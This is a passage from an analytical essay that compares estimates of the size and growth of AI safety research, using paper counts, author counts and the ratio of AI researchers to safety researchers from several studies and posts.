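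A keyword search produced 42 candidate clusters of papers. Toner and Acharya read titles and then abstracts, and kept eight clusters, which contained 15,197 papers. All AI clusters together contained more than 1.9 million papers, so the safety clusters made up less than 1% of AI papers.

Of the 15,197 papers, 4,406 came from a single cluster that was almost entirely about adversarial examples. Another 2,252 were about robots that learn from people, mostly by copying demonstrations. Toner and Acharya called the decision to include learning from demonstrations borderline, and thought much of the reward-learning work had other motives, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. Excluding both clusters would reduce the total by 44%.

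They also found a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI, which they described separately because it was not mainly technical. Its most-cited works included Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They judged about 41% of the cluster, or roughly 520 papers, relevant to AI safety. Their samples from the eight main clusters imply around 12,500 relevant papers in the same database, 24 times as many. Some narrow-sense research is certainly among the 12,500, so the true gap between the two senses is smaller, but the definition alone can still change the count from hundreds of papers to many thousands.

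Definitions explain less of the gap between the 48 conference papers and ETO's total, which comes mostly from ETO's wider coverage. If ETO's article counts grew at a steady rate, it had about 9,000 safety articles for 2022, nearly 190 times as many as the conferences, and about 287,000 AI articles of all kinds, 57 times as many. The share that counted as safety was only two or three times as high in ETO's data as at the conferences.

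### Adding the forum posts

*Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) includes some of the writing that conference counts miss. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, where researchers can post papers without waiting for a journal or conference. The combined number published each year rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022.

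That is at least a twentyfold increase in five years, or 82% a year, which surely overstates the field's growth. The count for 2017 is low partly because the Alignment Forum, a major outlet, did not open until 2018. The count for the last year is incomplete because Kirchner and colleagues collected the posts in March 2022.

Their arXiv papers also seemed to drop off sharply after 2019. They suspected a gap in their collection, which they had built by extending a bibliography from 2020. To fill it, they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it on arXiv's AI section. It selected 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as they had gathered by hand. This larger set showed growth about as fast as the forum's instead of a decline.

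The classifier was not very precise, though. Given one alignment paper and one paper from the wider AI literature that alignment researchers cite, it would score the alignment paper higher about three times in four. Many of the 4,621 were probably not alignment research. Even so, the result undermines McAleese's reply to a reader who asked about paper counts. He said forum posts had grown much faster than arXiv papers, which is true only of the uncorrected data.

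### From papers to people

None of these sources gives a yearly number of safety authors. Kirchner and colleagues report how many articles each researcher wrote, but only for all years combined. Most wrote fewer than five, and a few wrote more than 60, including S. Armstrong, who wrote at least 239. If a writer that prolific publishes nothing for a year, the number of articles falls noticeably while the number of researchers hardly changes.

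The notes to a slide in State of AI (2022) give yearly author counts for machine learning as a whole. Someone working on the slides ran a short script on each conference's poster schedule to extract the distinct names. The notes give two figures for each conference, which aren't clearly labeled but appear to be for 2021 and 2022.

| Conference | Authors, 2021 | Authors, 2022 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
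| NeurIPS | 7,497 | 8,872 | 18% |
| ICML | 3,864 | 4,332 | 12% |
| ICLR | 3,112 | 4,115 | 32% |
| Total, with repeats | 14,473 | 17,319 | 20% |

The number of papers at the same conferences rose by only 7% that year, so using papers to estimate the growth in authors would have underestimated it by a factor of almost three. Paper counts can easily overstate growth too. Safety papers rose from 31 to 48 between 2021 and 2022, which could have happened with no new researchers if each existing one had published about half as many papers again.

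With some generous assumptions, the two sets of figures give a rough number of people. In 2022 there were about 3.5 distinct author names per accepted paper, so if safety papers were typical, the 48 safety papers had about 166 authors. The true number could be higher, because an author with several papers at one conference is counted only once in the 3.5, and few people would have written several of the 48. If each paper had five separate authors, the total would be 240.

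These figures don't confirm the headcounts, even though 166 is within Levin's range and 240 is not far below McAleese's 277, because they describe different groups of people. A student who helped with one robustness paper would be among the 166, while a full-time researcher who wrote only for the Alignment Forum would not. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* finds that five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 by 2026, and concludes that most of the growth has come from outside the dedicated community. If that was already happening by 2022, safety papers would have increased faster than the number of people in McAleese's table.

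The papers show that the dedicated field did not shrink or stagnate while AI boomed, unless outsiders wrote nearly all the additional papers. They can't show whether the field had 150 or 300 full-time researchers, or whether that number grew by 20% or 40% a year.

### How many AI researchers for each safety researcher

People most often used the headcounts to compare safety researchers with everyone else in AI. In a March 2023 post, Aschenbrenner estimated that there were about 300 other people in AI for every safety researcher, and argued that hardly anyone was working on the problem. One reader found this encouraging, because it meant that humanity had not really tried yet.

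Aschenbrenner took his figure of 300 safety researchers from McAleese and called it plausible "if we're counting generously". He estimated the total number of machine learning researchers from attendance at ICML, reasoning that 30,000 people had attended in 2021, so the world plausibly had at least 100,000 researchers in the field. Attendance is a loose measure of the number of researchers. According to State of AI, ICML's papers that year had 3,864 authors, about one for every eight attendees, and the other attendees presumably included many students, engineers and recruiters.

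Todd had also used a figure of more than 100,000 in his 2022 Twitter thread. He compared it with 100 safety researchers, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. His later estimate of 300 would reduce the ratio to about 333 to 1. Leech's academic model starts with a population of about the same size, 84,000 to 103,000, but it covers only academics. A 2019 forum answer gave a much lower number of capabilities researchers, about 10,000. Compared with the 46 to 77 safety researchers in the LessWrong tally for 2018, that is a ratio of between 130 and 217 to 1.

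Benaich and Hogarth gave a much lower ratio in October 2022. Their slide on safety talent has a chart of researchers "by venue/field" labelled "30x", but they don't explain what the label compares. It almost certainly means authors at NeurIPS 2022 per safety researcher, since 8,872 ÷ 300 is 29.6. The same calculation gives about 14 for ICML or ICLR, and 58 for the three conferences together. A reader who took 30x for a ratio to the whole field would think safety researchers far less outnumbered than Aschenbrenner did. The slide's heading, which describes safety researchers as "orders of magnitude" fewer than those in the broader field, fits Aschenbrenner's figure better than it fits the 30x in the chart.

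Counting everyone who submits a paper gives a larger number than counting only those whose papers are accepted. The LessWrong post *Unintentional AI safety research* made the same comparison using the 15,920 people who submitted to NeurIPS in 2019, nearly twice the number of authors with accepted papers in 2022.

McAleese had a different objection to the figure of 100,000. In a footnote to his 2022 estimate, he wrote that he would count only people who pushed the state of the art forward as capabilities researchers, which would make his number far lower. He didn't give a number, but he thought it was almost certainly larger than the number of safety researchers. Jacob Hilton estimated that OpenAI had roughly 100 capabilities researchers, and DeepMind had over 1,000 employees of all kinds. The table uses a worldwide total of 2,000 for McAleese's definition, purely as an illustration.

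| Who counts as an AI researcher | Number | Ratio with 100 safety researchers | Ratio with 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People advancing the state of the art (illustration) | 2,000 | 20 | 7 |
| Authors at NeurIPS 2022 | 8,872 | 89 | 30 |
| Capabilities researchers, 2019 forum answer | 10,000 | 100 | 33 |
| People submitting to NeurIPS 2019 | 15,920 | 159 | 53 |
| People attending ICML 2021 | 30,000 | 300 | 100 |
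| Todd's and Aschenbrenner's figure | 100,000 | 1,000 | 333 |

The ratio ranges from 7 to 1,000, and it depends much more on which AI researchers are counted than on which safety headcount is used. McAleese's rule makes sense if the question is whether safety research can keep up with the companies building the most powerful systems, because someone who trains a standard model to read X-rays does little to advance those systems. The larger number is also reasonable, because ordinary academic research trains the people those companies hire and produces some of the ideas they use.

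But anyone who counts that sort of indirect contribution to capabilities should also count indirect contributions to safety. Aschenbrenner compared people working specifically on the risks of advanced AI with everyone in machine learning, whatever they worked on. Comparing papers with papers is more even. In 2022, the three conferences accepted 103 other papers for each safety paper. Toner and Acharya's clusters give a ratio of about 124 to 1, and ETO's estimate that safety is 2% of AI research gives 49 to 1. All three ratios are well below 300 to 1, even though the conference figure leaves out the forum posts and preprints where much of the narrow field published.

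The ratios within companies vary just as much. Aschenbrenner compared the seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team with a total staff of about 400, a ratio of 57 to 1. Jacob Hilton's figures from seven months earlier give about 3 to 1 for the same company, because he left out staff who weren't researchers and also counted practical alignment work. Dividing Hilton's 100 researchers by Aschenbrenner's seven gives 14 to 1.
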